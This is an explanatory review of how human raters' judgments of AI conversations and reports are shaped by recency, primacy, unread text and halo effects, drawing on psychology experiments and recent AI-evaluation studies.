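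*Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019) reports a laboratory study in which people did complex tasks on the web that could take several searches. Their satisfaction with the whole session correlated most strongly with their satisfaction with the last search, which the researchers called a recency effect. But people often keep searching until they find what they need or give up. The last search then either solved the problem or made them quit, and in both cases it is a good indication of how the session went.

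The same study shows that ratings of individual turns aren't independent either. People's satisfaction with one search depended partly on the other searches in the session, which may have set their expectations. If a rater marks turn 5 as poor because turn 4 was excellent, a regression would still use that rating as a measure of turn 5 alone.

### What the regression weights leave open

A regression can show which turns help predict an overall rating when the other turns are taken into account. This is useful for forecasting ratings, but it doesn't show why a turn predicts the rating. A high weight on the last turn has at least three possible explanations: the rater remembers that turn best, it has the largest consequences, or it gives the clearest view of how good the chatbot is.

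To illustrate the second reason, suppose a coding assistant makes the same error in two conversations. In one, the error comes in turn 2, the user complains, and the assistant fixes it in turn 3. In the other, the error comes in turn 10 and the user leaves with broken code. Raters should give the second conversation a lower score. Across thousands of conversations like these, a regression would find that late errors lower scores more than early ones, even though no rater had forgotten the early errors.

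Weights on early turns can be misleading too. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked 334 people to have three five-minute conversations with a chatbot on topics such as gratitude or depression, and to report how happy they felt after each one. The researchers measured how much more or less positive each of the participant's messages was than expected. In predicting happiness, this difference had a weight of 2.20 for the first message, 0.97 for the last, and 0.55 for the messages in between, which was not statistically significant.

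Heffner and colleagues describe this as evidence for both primacy and recency effects. However, participants wrote the first message before the chatbot replied, responding to a prompt about an assigned topic. Someone who had just written about feeling depressed was likely to feel worse afterwards than someone who had written about feeling grateful, whatever the chatbot did. Participants were also reporting their mood, and a person can feel sad after an excellent conversation about a sad subject. So the large first weight is poor evidence that raters give extra weight to a chatbot's opening reply.

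### Moving the same failure

An experiment can avoid many of these problems by giving participants the same failure at different times. In *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, Følstad, Law and van As (2024) had 257 people in the UK ask a fictional bank's chatbot for help with three tasks, such as reporting an unknown transaction. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version that failed on the first task, the second, the third or none. The task that failed was the same wherever it came in the order. Each time, the chatbot misunderstood the request, asked the user to rephrase it, and then said it couldn't help. The chatbot was an older kind that matched requests to scripted answers, so its failures were easy to control.

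Participants rated their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 7 after each task, then rated their overall trust at the end. Half had high-stakes tasks and half had routine ones, but this made no significant difference to overall trust. Averaged across the two groups, overall trust was 5.20 when nothing went wrong. It fell to 4.35 when the chatbot failed on the first task, 3.85 when it failed on the second, and 3.50 when it failed on the third and last, so the same failure lowered overall trust twice as much at the end as at the beginning.

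The table compares people's actual overall trust with what they would have reported under each of the two rules from the previous section. One rule averages the ratings they gave after each of the three tasks, and the other averages only the worst and the last of those ratings.

| Failed task | Actual overall trust | Plain average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.35 | 4.29 | 3.45 |
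| Second | 3.85 | 4.06 | 3.26 |
| Third | 3.50 | 4.08 | 1.19 |

The plain average fits well when the failure comes first, but it barely changes as the failure moves later. The peak-end score falls much too far when the failure comes last. It also predicts only a small difference between failing on the first task and failing on the second, because both conversations have the same worst moment and a successful end. People's trust fell by half a point between those two cases. Their answers look more like an average that gives each task more weight than the one before it.

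Følstad and colleagues suggest that the latest failure may be easiest to recall, or that successful tasks after an early failure may make up for it. Everyone in the three failure groups saw two successes and one failure, so both explanations describe an effect of order. If recall is responsible, showing people the whole transcript before they answer should reduce the effect. If people think the later successes made up for the early failure, they might give the same answer even with the transcript in front of them.

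Trust also differs from quality. Someone deciding whether to depend on a chatbot is predicting how it will behave next, and might reasonably treat a recent failure as better evidence than an old one. A rater scoring a finished conversation is supposed to judge what happened, so this reason for giving recent turns more weight doesn't apply. The experiment is strong evidence that timing affects trust, but weaker evidence about overall quality ratings.

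A failure might also seem worse when it follows good performance. *Getting to Know Each Other* (2018) tested how well a small humanoid robot could persuade people to agree with its rankings on two tasks. The robot made conversational errors during the first task, the second or neither. Errors reduced its influence on the second task but not on the first. Some people also had a friendly conversation with the robot between the tasks. This helped the robot recover from errors in the first task but made errors in the second more harmful. The researchers attributed the greater harm to the contrast with the good performance that came before.

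The bank experiment can't rule out this kind of contrast. People's trust in the chatbot for the failed task was about equally low wherever the failure occurred, but the averages ran from 1.03 to 1.19 on a scale that starts at 1. People who found the late failure worse could hardly have given a lower rating, so the similar averages are weak evidence that people found the failure equally bad at the time.

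Good endings may have less influence than bad ones. *Which Moments Matter Most* (2024) describes three experiments in which consumers judged customer service and leisure scenarios where something good or bad happened at different points. A bad incident at the end had a disproportionate effect on the overall evaluation, but only among people with a stronger sense of control over the situation. A good incident at the end did not have a disproportionate effect. These experiments didn't involve AI, but they give a reason to doubt that a cheerful closing line would raise ratings as much as a late error lowers them.

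### How much the worst turn counts

The peak-end rule also predicts that the worst turn will have a disproportionate effect on the overall rating. Researchers often assume that a few turns decide how people feel about a conversation. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), for example, argues that ratings of whole conversations can dilute these key turns. If so, the worst turn would count for too little in the overall score, the opposite of a peak effect.

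The bank experiment gives a rough estimate of how much one task counts toward overall trust. People's trust in the chatbot for the critical task averaged about 5.1 when it handled the task properly and about 1.1 when it failed, a loss of 4 points. Overall trust fell by 0.85, 1.35 or 1.70 points, depending on when the failure happened, which is about 21%, 34% or 43% of the 4-point loss. If people had weighed the three tasks equally, each would have counted for 33%.

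Averaged over the three positions, the failure carried almost exactly a third of the weight. It was by far the worst moment of the conversation, but people don't seem to have given it extra weight for that. Its weight depended on how late it came. The estimate compares averages from two slightly different questions, one about a single task and one about the chatbot in general, so it could miss a modest peak effect. But it is hard to reconcile with a rule that gives the worst moment half the weight.

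Siro and colleagues' raters also forgave some bad turns. Of the replies judged irrelevant, 43% came from conversations rated satisfactory overall, compared with 96% of relevant replies. An irrelevant film suggestion is a minor fault, though, and the user can ask for another. Raters might be much less forgiving if a chatbot invented a medical dose or deleted a file.

To test this on raters of current AI systems, researchers could insert one bad reply near the beginning, in the middle or at the end of a long conversation. The reply would have to be self-contained. They could test both a mild fault and a serious one. Other raters would judge the reply on its own to confirm that it seemed equally bad in each place, using a scale with enough low scores to distinguish between bad replies. Some raters would score the conversation immediately, some after a delay, and some after rereading it. Smith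 and colleagues cite older experiments in which recency effects were strongest when people judged without delay. If the penalty for a late fault shrank after a delay or a second reading, memory would be the likely cause. If it stayed the same, raters would probably be reacting to the contrast with earlier turns, or would believe that endings matter more.

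## First impressions and unread text

People who rate conversations tend to give later turns more weight, but people who rate documents may do the opposite, for two reasons. A rater forms a view of a report in its first few paragraphs, and that view may change how they interpret the rest. A rater can also stop reading, and the paragraphs they never reach can't affect the score. Almost all the evidence on early impressions comes from general psychology, whereas several recent experiments have recorded what people read when they judge AI responses.

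### How early traits colour later ones

In the classic experiment on first impressions, reported in *Forming impressions of personality*, Asch (1946) read 34 people a list of adjectives describing an imaginary person: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. Another 24 people heard the same words in reverse order. Listeners then wrote a short sketch of the person and chose other traits that seemed to fit. Most people who heard "intelligent" first described an able person with a few faults, while most who heard "envious" first described someone whose problems got in the way of their abilities. Both groups would have formed the same impression if they had simply added up the traits.

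Asch thought the early words counted more because they gave the impression a direction and listeners interpreted the later words to fit it, not merely because they came early. "Impulsive" and "critical" can be good or bad, and people tended to take them more favourably after "intelligent" than after "envious". One listener who heard "intelligent" first excused the person's stubbornness as that of someone who knows what they are talking about.

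A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. Fifty-two people heard the first three words as a description of one person and the last three as a description of another, then learned that both lists described the same person. Thirty-two of them had difficulty forming a single impression, compared with 9 of 24 people who had heard all six words together. People found it harder to reconcile the two halves once they had interpreted each one separately.

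The opening doesn't always determine the overall impression. When Asch put "evasive" at the end of an otherwise respectable list, some listeners ignored it, but others said it had changed their whole view of the person. Another 24 people heard the six original words in both orders, and 10 reported no change in their impression. Some of those 10 said they had waited for the whole list before forming one.

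A rater's early impression of an AI response would probably matter most for ambiguous passages. Suppose a legal memo says on page four that the courts have not settled a question. A rater may take this as honest caution if page one described the client's problem accurately, but as an excuse for not doing the research if page one got the client's name wrong. An early mistake is a reason to doubt what follows, but it doesn't determine whether the sentence about the courts is true, and the task's owner would want the rater to check it.

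*The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation* (Sullivan, 2019), a later study, found that order had a small effect on how people judged descriptions. People typically rate "fun, witty, and vicious" more favourably than "vicious, witty, and fun". Sullivan also tested whether people give the first words more weight because they assume speakers put the most important information first, but found no evidence for this. That assumption would often be correct for a report, because writers put their main findings in an opening summary. Giving the summary extra weight may therefore be reasonable.

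The effect may also disappear when people have more to go on than a few adjectives. In *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020), 1,395 people judged videos of real behaviour in ten different situations. The researchers expected early judgments to shape the overall impression, but later judgments were more closely associated with it. This could be partly because a viewer judging the tenth video has already seen the person in the other nine, so that judgment is bound to resemble the overall one. Even so, the result is evidence against a strong primacy effect. A long AI report is more like the ten videos than a list of six adjectives, because it also gives raters more to go on.

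### The belief-adjustment model

Asch's theory explains how an opening could shape a judgment, but not when it will outweigh the ending. In 1992, Hogarth and Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model to predict when people show primacy, recency or neither. In the model, a person starts from their current belief, looks at the next piece of evidence, and moves the belief up or down:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × (s(xₖ) − R)

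Here Sₖ is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, after the kth piece of evidence, xₖ, and Sₖ₋₁ is their belief before it. The term s(xₖ) is how favourable they find the evidence, R is the reference point they compare it with, and wₖ controls how far the belief moves.

The reference point R depends on the task. People deciding whether each piece counts for or against a claim use R = 0, and s(xₖ) runs from −1 to 1. People estimating an amount, such as average quality, use their current belief as R, so each piece moves the belief towards its own value.

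When people weigh evidence for and against a claim, the weight wₖ also depends on their current belief, Sₖ₋₁. It is αSₖ₋₁ for unfavourable evidence and β(1 − Sₖ₋₁) for favourable evidence, where α and β measure sensitivity to each kind. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that this creates a contrast effect, in which a higher current belief falls more after unfavourable evidence and rises less after favourable evidence.

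For example, a rater's belief that a report is good might start at 0.5, with α and β both equal to 1. The report has one strong passage, worth +0.6, and one weak passage, worth −0.6, and the rater updates their belief after reading each one.

| Order | After the first passage | After the second passage |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, then weak | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Weak, then strong | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

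The later passage has more influence on the final belief, which is a recency effect. The weak passage lowers the belief by 0.48 when it comes second, because the rater's opinion is higher by then and can drop more, but only by 0.30 when it comes first. If both passages are good, worth +0.6 and +0.3, the rater ends at 0.86 in either order, so the model predicts recency only for mixed evidence.

*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model and found a recency effect when the evidence was mixed. The effect was larger when the pieces of evidence differed more in value, and it persisted after training to help people understand the task.

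### Judging once, at the end

People who give only one judgment at the end may use a different method. They may take the first piece of evidence as a starting point and adjust it once for everything that follows. If they are estimating average quality, the formula becomes:

final score = first segment + w × (average of the other segments − first segment)

If the four segments of a response deserve 8, 8, 4 and 4 out of 10, their mean is 6 and the last three average 5.33. A rater who starts at 8 has to move three-quarters of the way towards 5.33 to reach 6. A rater who moves only halfway gives 6.67. If the order is reversed, the same rater starts at 4 and moves halfway towards 6.67, which gives 5.33. Adjusting too little produces a primacy effect, and adjusting too much produces a recency effect. The rater has to move a larger share of the way when the response is longer. With ten segments,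 reaching the mean takes nine-tenths of the distance.

*Number averaging behavior* (1970) reports a simple version of this task. People saw a series of numbers one at a time and guessed the average only at the end. In both experiments, the earlier numbers had more influence on the guesses. Asch's explanation, that people reinterpret later information, can't easily account for this, because a number's meaning doesn't depend on what came before it.

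Hogarth and Einhorn expected the difficulty of the material to matter too. It is hard to hold many complex pieces of evidence in mind, so people may update their opinion as they go along even when they have to report it only once. For mixed evidence, the model makes these predictions:

| Material | Judgment after each piece | One judgment at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A few simple pieces | Recency | Primacy |
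| Complex pieces | Recency | Recency |

The model also allows for people becoming less sensitive to new evidence over a long series, which favours primacy. A long AI report is also complex, so these tendencies work against each other and the model gives no firm prediction for a rater who scores it once.

In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case with four pieces of evidence from the prosecution and four from the defence. Some estimated the probability of guilt after every piece, and others only after each set of four. Those who gave estimates after every piece put the final probability at 67% on average when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence came last. Among those who gave estimates only after each set, the order made no significant difference.

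In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second set all at once. Their final estimates were 61% when the prosecution came last and 55% when the defence did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Evidence that came last apparently got extra weight only when people judged it piece by piece. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who judge all the evidence at once build a story to explain it, so the order matters less. Hogarth and Einhorn had predicted a recency effect in a complex task like this one, whether people judged the evidence piece by piece or all at once.

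These results make the recency effect in conversation ratings less surprising, because those raters were judging step by step. The crowdworkers in Smith and colleagues' experiment marked every reply before giving a final score, and the bank chatbot's users rated their trust after every task. A rater who reads a whole report and then gives one score is more like the participants who judged whole sets.

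Memory demands and question wording can also change the order effect. Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, review experiments in which people judged whether one thing causes another from a series of examples. Some found primacy and others found recency, and the effects were generally subtle. People shifted towards recency when they had to keep something else in mind, possibly because this made it harder to hold on to an early hypothesis. In one experiment, people roughly averaged all the examples when asked how strong the relationship was, but gave recent examples more weight when predicting what would happen next. A rater might likewise weigh the parts of a report differently when asked how good it is than when asked whether they would trust the same AI system again.

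Findings about people may not apply to AI judges. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths found that the timing of the question affects language models and people differently.

### What raters read before they choose

All these theories assume that people have read the evidence. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) checked whether raters do by recording how people read pairs of AI responses. Their interface blurred all the text, and participants moved the mouse over it to reveal a little at a time. The researchers logged which words each person uncovered and for how long. They recruited 300 native English speakers online and paid each $3 to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs in the resulting dataset, PreferRead.

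Participants rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response, apart from the label "Assistant:", but they skipped more as the response went on. On average, they skipped 21.71 of 130 words (roughly 17%) in the responses they rejected and 15.63 of 142 (roughly 11%) in those they chose. They also skipped more towards the end of rejected responses than towards the end of chosen ones. De Langis and colleagues suggest that people often recognised the weaker response early and so read less of it.

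Participants also reread something in 54% of trials. Rereading meant leaving a section for another one and then returning to it for at least a second. Participants reread their chosen response in 38.4% of cases, the prompt in 26.1%, and the rejected response in 25.4%. Among those who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last.

de Langis and colleagues interpret this last visit as a final check before submitting the choice. If so, people were checking the strengths of the response they preferred more often than the faults of the other one. But rereading could also have changed some people's minds. Someone who was leaning towards A, went back to B, and noticed that it answered the question better would also appear in the data as having reread the chosen response.

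Reading less didn't seem to make people disagree more. Pairs of raters who agreed had uncovered 58% of the words on average, and pairs who disagreed had uncovered 57%. But agreement doesn't show that a judgment is correct. If neither rater reads the last paragraph of a response, they may agree and both miss an invented court case in it.

Raters who uncovered 58% of the words may have missed less than 42% of the content. The researchers counted a word only if the mouse stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds, and readers pass quickly over words like "a" and "the". This is normal even in short texts. In the laboratory eye-tracking study *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), 24 people with at least a master's degree judged AI responses averaging 58 words, and their eyes didn't settle on about half of the words. The rise in skipping towards the end is better evidence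 of unread text in PreferRead, since short words appear throughout a response.

The biggest limitation for longer outputs is that the responses in PreferRead were short. The researchers excluded items above the 90th percentile for length, and the longest response they kept had 338 words. The prompt and both responses together averaged 356 words, less than a page of a typical research report. It is also unclear how the interface affected people. In a pilot, some participants complained that the mouse slowed them down, which might have encouraged them to skip text, although others said it helped them focus.

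The responses came from a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, when chatbots made more obvious mistakes. One response to a question about flavouring beef patties turned into a discussion of mayonnaise as a weapon. A rater can spot such a failure quickly, and it may be sensible to stop reading there. When two strong models write competing reports, a serious fault is less likely to be obvious in the first paragraph, so a rater who stops early is more likely to miss something important.

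### Webcams and longer answers

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that used stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, and let people read normally. Crowdworkers questioned the models about topics they had chosen. While people read, the researchers recorded mouse position and used a webcam to estimate where each person was looking, about ten times a second. After each question, participants rated a single answer or chose between two.

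People paid more attention to the early part of a response than to the rest. They reached the end of short responses quickly and then went back over them. With longer responses, they progressed more slowly and spent more of their time on the early part. This suggests that the skipping in PreferRead would increase with longer texts, though the responses here were chat answers, not reports of many pages.

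Some workers read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then went back, and some barely read the response at all. Chang and colleagues had already removed 24 of the original 83 workers through quality checks that included how much of the text each had viewed, so the remaining 59 were probably more attentive than unscreened crowdworkers.

Page layout also affected where people looked. On the right-hand response, they concentrated on the opening words, but on the left-hand one they looked more at the end of the first line and the beginning of the next few. Webcams do not track reading very accurately, so the general preference for the top of a response is more trustworthy than the exact words people looked at.

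The further people read in a response, the more likely they were to prefer it, although this levelled off for those who had read very little or a great deal. Chang and colleagues explain that people tend to finish a response they like. Reading further could also lead people to prefer a response, because they can't credit a good passage they haven't reached. A model that saw only the text predicted people's choices with 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while one that used mouse and webcam data on their reading reached 64%.

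In the laboratory experiment, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that people spent slightly more time per word on responses that the original dataset's raters had rejected, so longer reading isn't always a sign of approval. Both findings can be true, since a reader might slow down over a confusing sentence and still spend less time on the whole response because they give up sooner.

### How stopping early favours the opening

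If raters stop reading at different points, the opening gets extra weight even if each rater weighs everything they read equally. In a ten-segment response where 10% of the remaining raters stop after each segment, only about 39% of raters read the last one. If each rater's score is a plain average over the segments they read, the first segment gets about 27% of the weight across all raters and the last gets about 4%, compared with 10% each under equal weighting.

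The 10% rate is only an illustration, and in practice a rater's decision to stop will depend on what they have read. A rater may give up after a weak opening and never see the excellent analysis on page six. A strong opening may persuade them to keep reading, which makes them more likely to find the mistake on page eight. Unread text may therefore harm responses with weak openings more reliably than it helps those with strong ones.

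Raters are sometimes right to stop reading early. If a response begins by answering the wrong question, the rater may already know enough to prefer the other one, and the task's owner would have little reason to object. The owner would object if a rater approved a medical report without reading the final paragraph, which gave a dangerous dose. An error the rater never reads has no effect on the rating, however serious it is. A good first impression is less decisive, because a rater who trusts the report may still be shocked by the dose when they see it.

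Researchers could separate the effects of first impressions and unread text by giving raters the same report with either a strong or a weak opening. Some raters would read as they normally do. Others would answer factual questions about every part before giving an overall score, so that they had to read the whole report. Unread text would be the likely cause if the opening changed only the first group's scores, but early impressions would be a better explanation if it changed both groups' scores equally. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts to encourage raters to finish.

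### When raters reach the ending

Conversation studies can find strong recency effects while reading studies find that readers neglect endings, because the two tasks demand different amounts of reading. Someone talking to a chatbot usually has to read each reply before answering it, so they have read the earlier turns by the time they reach the last one. Someone judging a finished report can make up their mind after the first page, and the ending can sway only the raters who reach it.

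A group of raters could contain both kinds of people. In the example with ten segments, the 61% of raters who stop early give the last segment no weight. If the other 39% give it 26% of the weight in their judgment, its average weight across the whole group is about 10%, the same as under equal weighting. A researcher who looked only at the scores might conclude that the ending had no special influence, even though no rater gave it an equal share. To detect the two kinds of rater, the researcher would need to know how far each person had read.

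Raters of long reports can also skip ahead. The short replies in PreferRead gave raters little reason to do so, but a busy rater can use a report's headings to read the summary, glance at a few pages and go straight to the conclusion. The opening and ending would then get extra weight, and errors in the middle would be easiest to miss.

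## The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when a general impression, or a judgment of one quality, influences judgments of other qualities. For example, a report can seem more accurate because it is well written. Similarly, a rater who likes the opening of a report may read its later pages more favourably. Asking raters for several scores instead of one doesn't necessarily prevent the halo effect, because they may base all the scores on the same impression.

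### Cadets and a lecturer

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the effect in 1920. In one of Thorndike's examples, reported in *Procedures in employment psychology*, one judge rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated with the ratings of leadership at 0.58, character at 0.64 and physique at 0.51. Intelligent cadets might well make better leaders, but it is hard to see why they should have much better physiques. The judge probably had a general opinion of each cadet that affected every rating.

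Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, pointed out that correlations between ratings can't prove a halo effect, since people with pleasant personalities might really be better looking on average. They instead ran an experiment in which 118 students watched a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology lecturer who spoke English with a strong accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version, and cold and distrustful of his students in the other. The students then rated how much they liked him and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

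Most students who saw the warm version found the lecturer's appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, but the overwhelming majority of the second group found it irritating. Another 34 students watched the interviews without sound, and their ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the versions. So the difference in the first two groups' ratings wasn't just because he looked better when he was being warm. The silent videos couldn't rule out a change in his accent.

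The students didn't notice the effect. Most of those asked said that how much they liked the lecturer had not influenced their other ratings. Students who saw the cold version believed the reverse, that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. If raters of AI outputs are equally unaware, telling them to ignore their general impression may not help much.

### Assertive text and missed errors

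In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) found signs of a halo effect in ratings of AI outputs. Their experiments used models from 2023 and earlier, which were much weaker than current ones. In the first experiment, crowdworkers checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, and a separate group gave the same texts overall scores from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, far more than factual errors did.

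As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that the same model had written for a different request. For example, a recipe for sloe gin is irrelevant to someone who asked for a news summary, but it can still be factually correct. The instructions told raters to judge relevance and factual accuracy separately. Raters correctly marked the mismatched responses as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. The researchers suspect that raters decided early that a response was bad and then assumed it contained other errors. Some raters may also have ignored the instructions and taken "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer to this request".

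The second experiment varied the style of the text. The researchers gave five models hidden instructions to sound cautious and unsure, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple words, or to use complex and technical language. They also collected outputs without any style instruction. Crowdworkers checked the resulting 1,500 outputs for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows how many outputs each group judged to contain a factual error, excluding refusals.

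| Hidden style instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Assertive outputs contained about twice as many factual errors as cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported less than a third as many in them. Crowdworkers reported errors at 57% of the researchers' rate for cautious text and only 9% for assertive text. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors crowdworkers reported.

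These figures are less precise than they look. If the 300 examples were spread evenly over the five styles, the researchers checked about 60 of each, so each of their percentages represents no more than about 15 faulty outputs. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their annotations were not strictly unbiased. Besides changing the tone, the instructions tended to make cautious outputs shorter, with fewer factual claims, which probably made them easier to check.

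The repetition results suggest that crowdworkers did more than treat confidence as a sign of accuracy. They found repetition in 1.2% of the assertive outputs, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. Without a style instruction, the figures were much closer, at 3.2% and 5.1%. A confident tone doesn't imply that a text avoids repetition, so a good overall impression is a more natural explanation for the gap. However, the researchers' 10.5% amounts to only about six outputs.

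Overall quality scores also correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Different people rated style and quality, so one person's halo effect can't explain these correlations. But better answers may simply sound more assertive.

### Later experiments on confident answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied how confident an AI model sounded while keeping its answer the same. Participants saw an answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question, with an explanation that usually began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. They estimated the probability that the answer was correct. More confident wording strongly increased these estimates for all three models tested.

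However, confident wording can be useful evidence that an answer is correct. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to its answer, participants were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Trusting a confident tone becomes a mistake when the tone has little to do with accuracy, as when a hidden instruction tells the model to sound authoritative.

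More recent work has found similar problems with newer systems and in other settings. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the finding beyond English. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding an explanation made people rely more on an AI system's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People also rated responses with explanations more highly, and one participant said that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete". Participants in both this experiment and the one by Steyvers and colleagues were deciding what to believe, which is not quite the same as scoring quality for pay.

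AI judges can show a similar effect. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had language models assess business models with an added sentence saying who backed them. Naming a famous investor or entrepreneur instead of an unknown person shifted the assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points.

### When separate scores rise and fall together

Public datasets often contain scores for several qualities of the same output. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 raters scored AI responses on five qualities, with at least three raters per response. Helpfulness scores correlated at 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity. In the earlier *HelpSteer* dataset (2023), helpfulness and correctness correlated at 0.85.

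Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became more important because nearly all the newer responses were coherent. But the change in method could also have raised the correlation. The original dataset had one rater per response, while the newer one averaged several, which removes some of the random variation that weakens correlations. The researchers also discarded responses when raters disagreed strongly about helpfulness, and the newer scores were more spread out.

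A strong halo effect would produce a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness, but incorrect answers are also rarely helpful. The lower correlations don't rule out a halo effect. Verbosity is neither good nor bad in itself, so a favourable impression wouldn't necessarily raise or lower its score. Coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4, which left little room for them to rise.

Other projects are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), people compared pairs of speech samples on five qualities and also chose the better one overall. The five judgments predicted the overall choice about 92% of the time. Raters may have weighed the qualities to reach a choice, or picked a favourite and then favoured it on every quality. The researchers caution that the result doesn't show what caused the choice. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized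 Dialogue* (2026) reports very high correlations among human and AI ratings of dialogue, with no clear distinction between categories. The researchers take this as a sign of stable judgment, but ratings based on a single general impression could also be stable.

### Telling a halo effect from real overlap

A small example shows why correlations can't settle the question. Suppose four responses have the true scores for correctness and clarity shown below. For each response, the rater forms an overall impression equal to the average of its two scores, then moves each score halfway towards that average.

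| Response | True correctness | True clarity | Impression | Correctness given | Clarity given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The true scores have a correlation of 0, but the rater's scores have a correlation of 0.6. If four other responses had true scores equal to the numbers in the last two columns, a rater with no halo effect would give them those same scores, and the correlation would again be 0.6. Someone who saw only the ratings couldn't tell which rater had the bias.

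An experimenter could tell a biased rater from an unbiased one by changing one quality and leaving the other alone, as Nisbett and Wilson tried to do. If someone rewrites response B to be as clear as D without changing any facts, the biased rater's impression rises to 4, and their correctness score rises from 3.5 to 4. An unbiased rater's correctness score stays the same.

Statistical corrections are a weaker substitute. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) estimated the halo effect in essay grading by removing the part of each score that the essay's quality and the rater's strictness could explain, then measuring how strongly the remainders correlated. For the same trained human raters, this correlation ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the analysis included only human raters, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included AI judges. Because the estimate depends so much on which raters are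 included, it can't show how large the effect is.

Collecting the scores separately can also help. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores from people who had first checked for errors correlated more strongly with nearly every kind of error than scores from people who had not. The checklist may have drawn their attention to errors, or the same impression may have affected both their error marks and their overall scores. Sunkavalli found that when AI judges scored each quality in a separate request, the typical remaining correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

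Using different raters for each quality stops one person's liking for a response from affecting both scores, but if clear prose impresses everyone, it will also impress the people rating correctness. Raters are better protected if they can't see the quality that might influence them. In *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), crowdworkers judged how natural a text sounded without seeing the data it was supposed to describe. They couldn't check its accuracy, so accuracy could hardly affect their ratings.

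### Why length might make it worse

The halo effect may be stronger in long outputs because forming an impression takes much less work than checking every claim. If each claim takes a minute to check, a short answer with five claims takes five minutes and a report with 100 takes more than an hour and a half. A rater can form an opinion of the writing in either one in a minute or two. This is an inference, but some evidence suggests that raters have little time to check even short texts. Hosking and colleagues asked error checkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and paid them £0.60 per pair of responses. Median pay was over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair.

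In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that easy-to-read text seems more truthful because of the halo effect, and that this matters most when raters need to inspect details. Nine of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals used rating scales to measure whether AI answers were factually correct and complete, although a rater can give a high score on such a scale without checking anything.

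Steyvers and colleagues come closest to testing the link between length and the halo effect. They compared long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, with short ones of 24 to 34 words and with bare statements of confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one of each, participants would have been more confident in the correct answer about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements (guessing would give 50%). Even the long explanations were shorter than a page, and participants may have taken length itself as a sign that an answer was correct. Raters of a 20-page report also have more chances to find an obvious error that spoils a good impression.

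A polished opening could create the impression, since raters are most likely to read that part. In a later experiment on lecturers, *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, people who had been led to believe that a lecturer was warm rated him as a more effective teacher. A confident executive summary might similarly make the analysis behind it seem more accurate. The explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment usually indicated the level of confidence in the first few words, but many of the uncertain ones also contained doubts later, so the opening may not have caused the whole effect.

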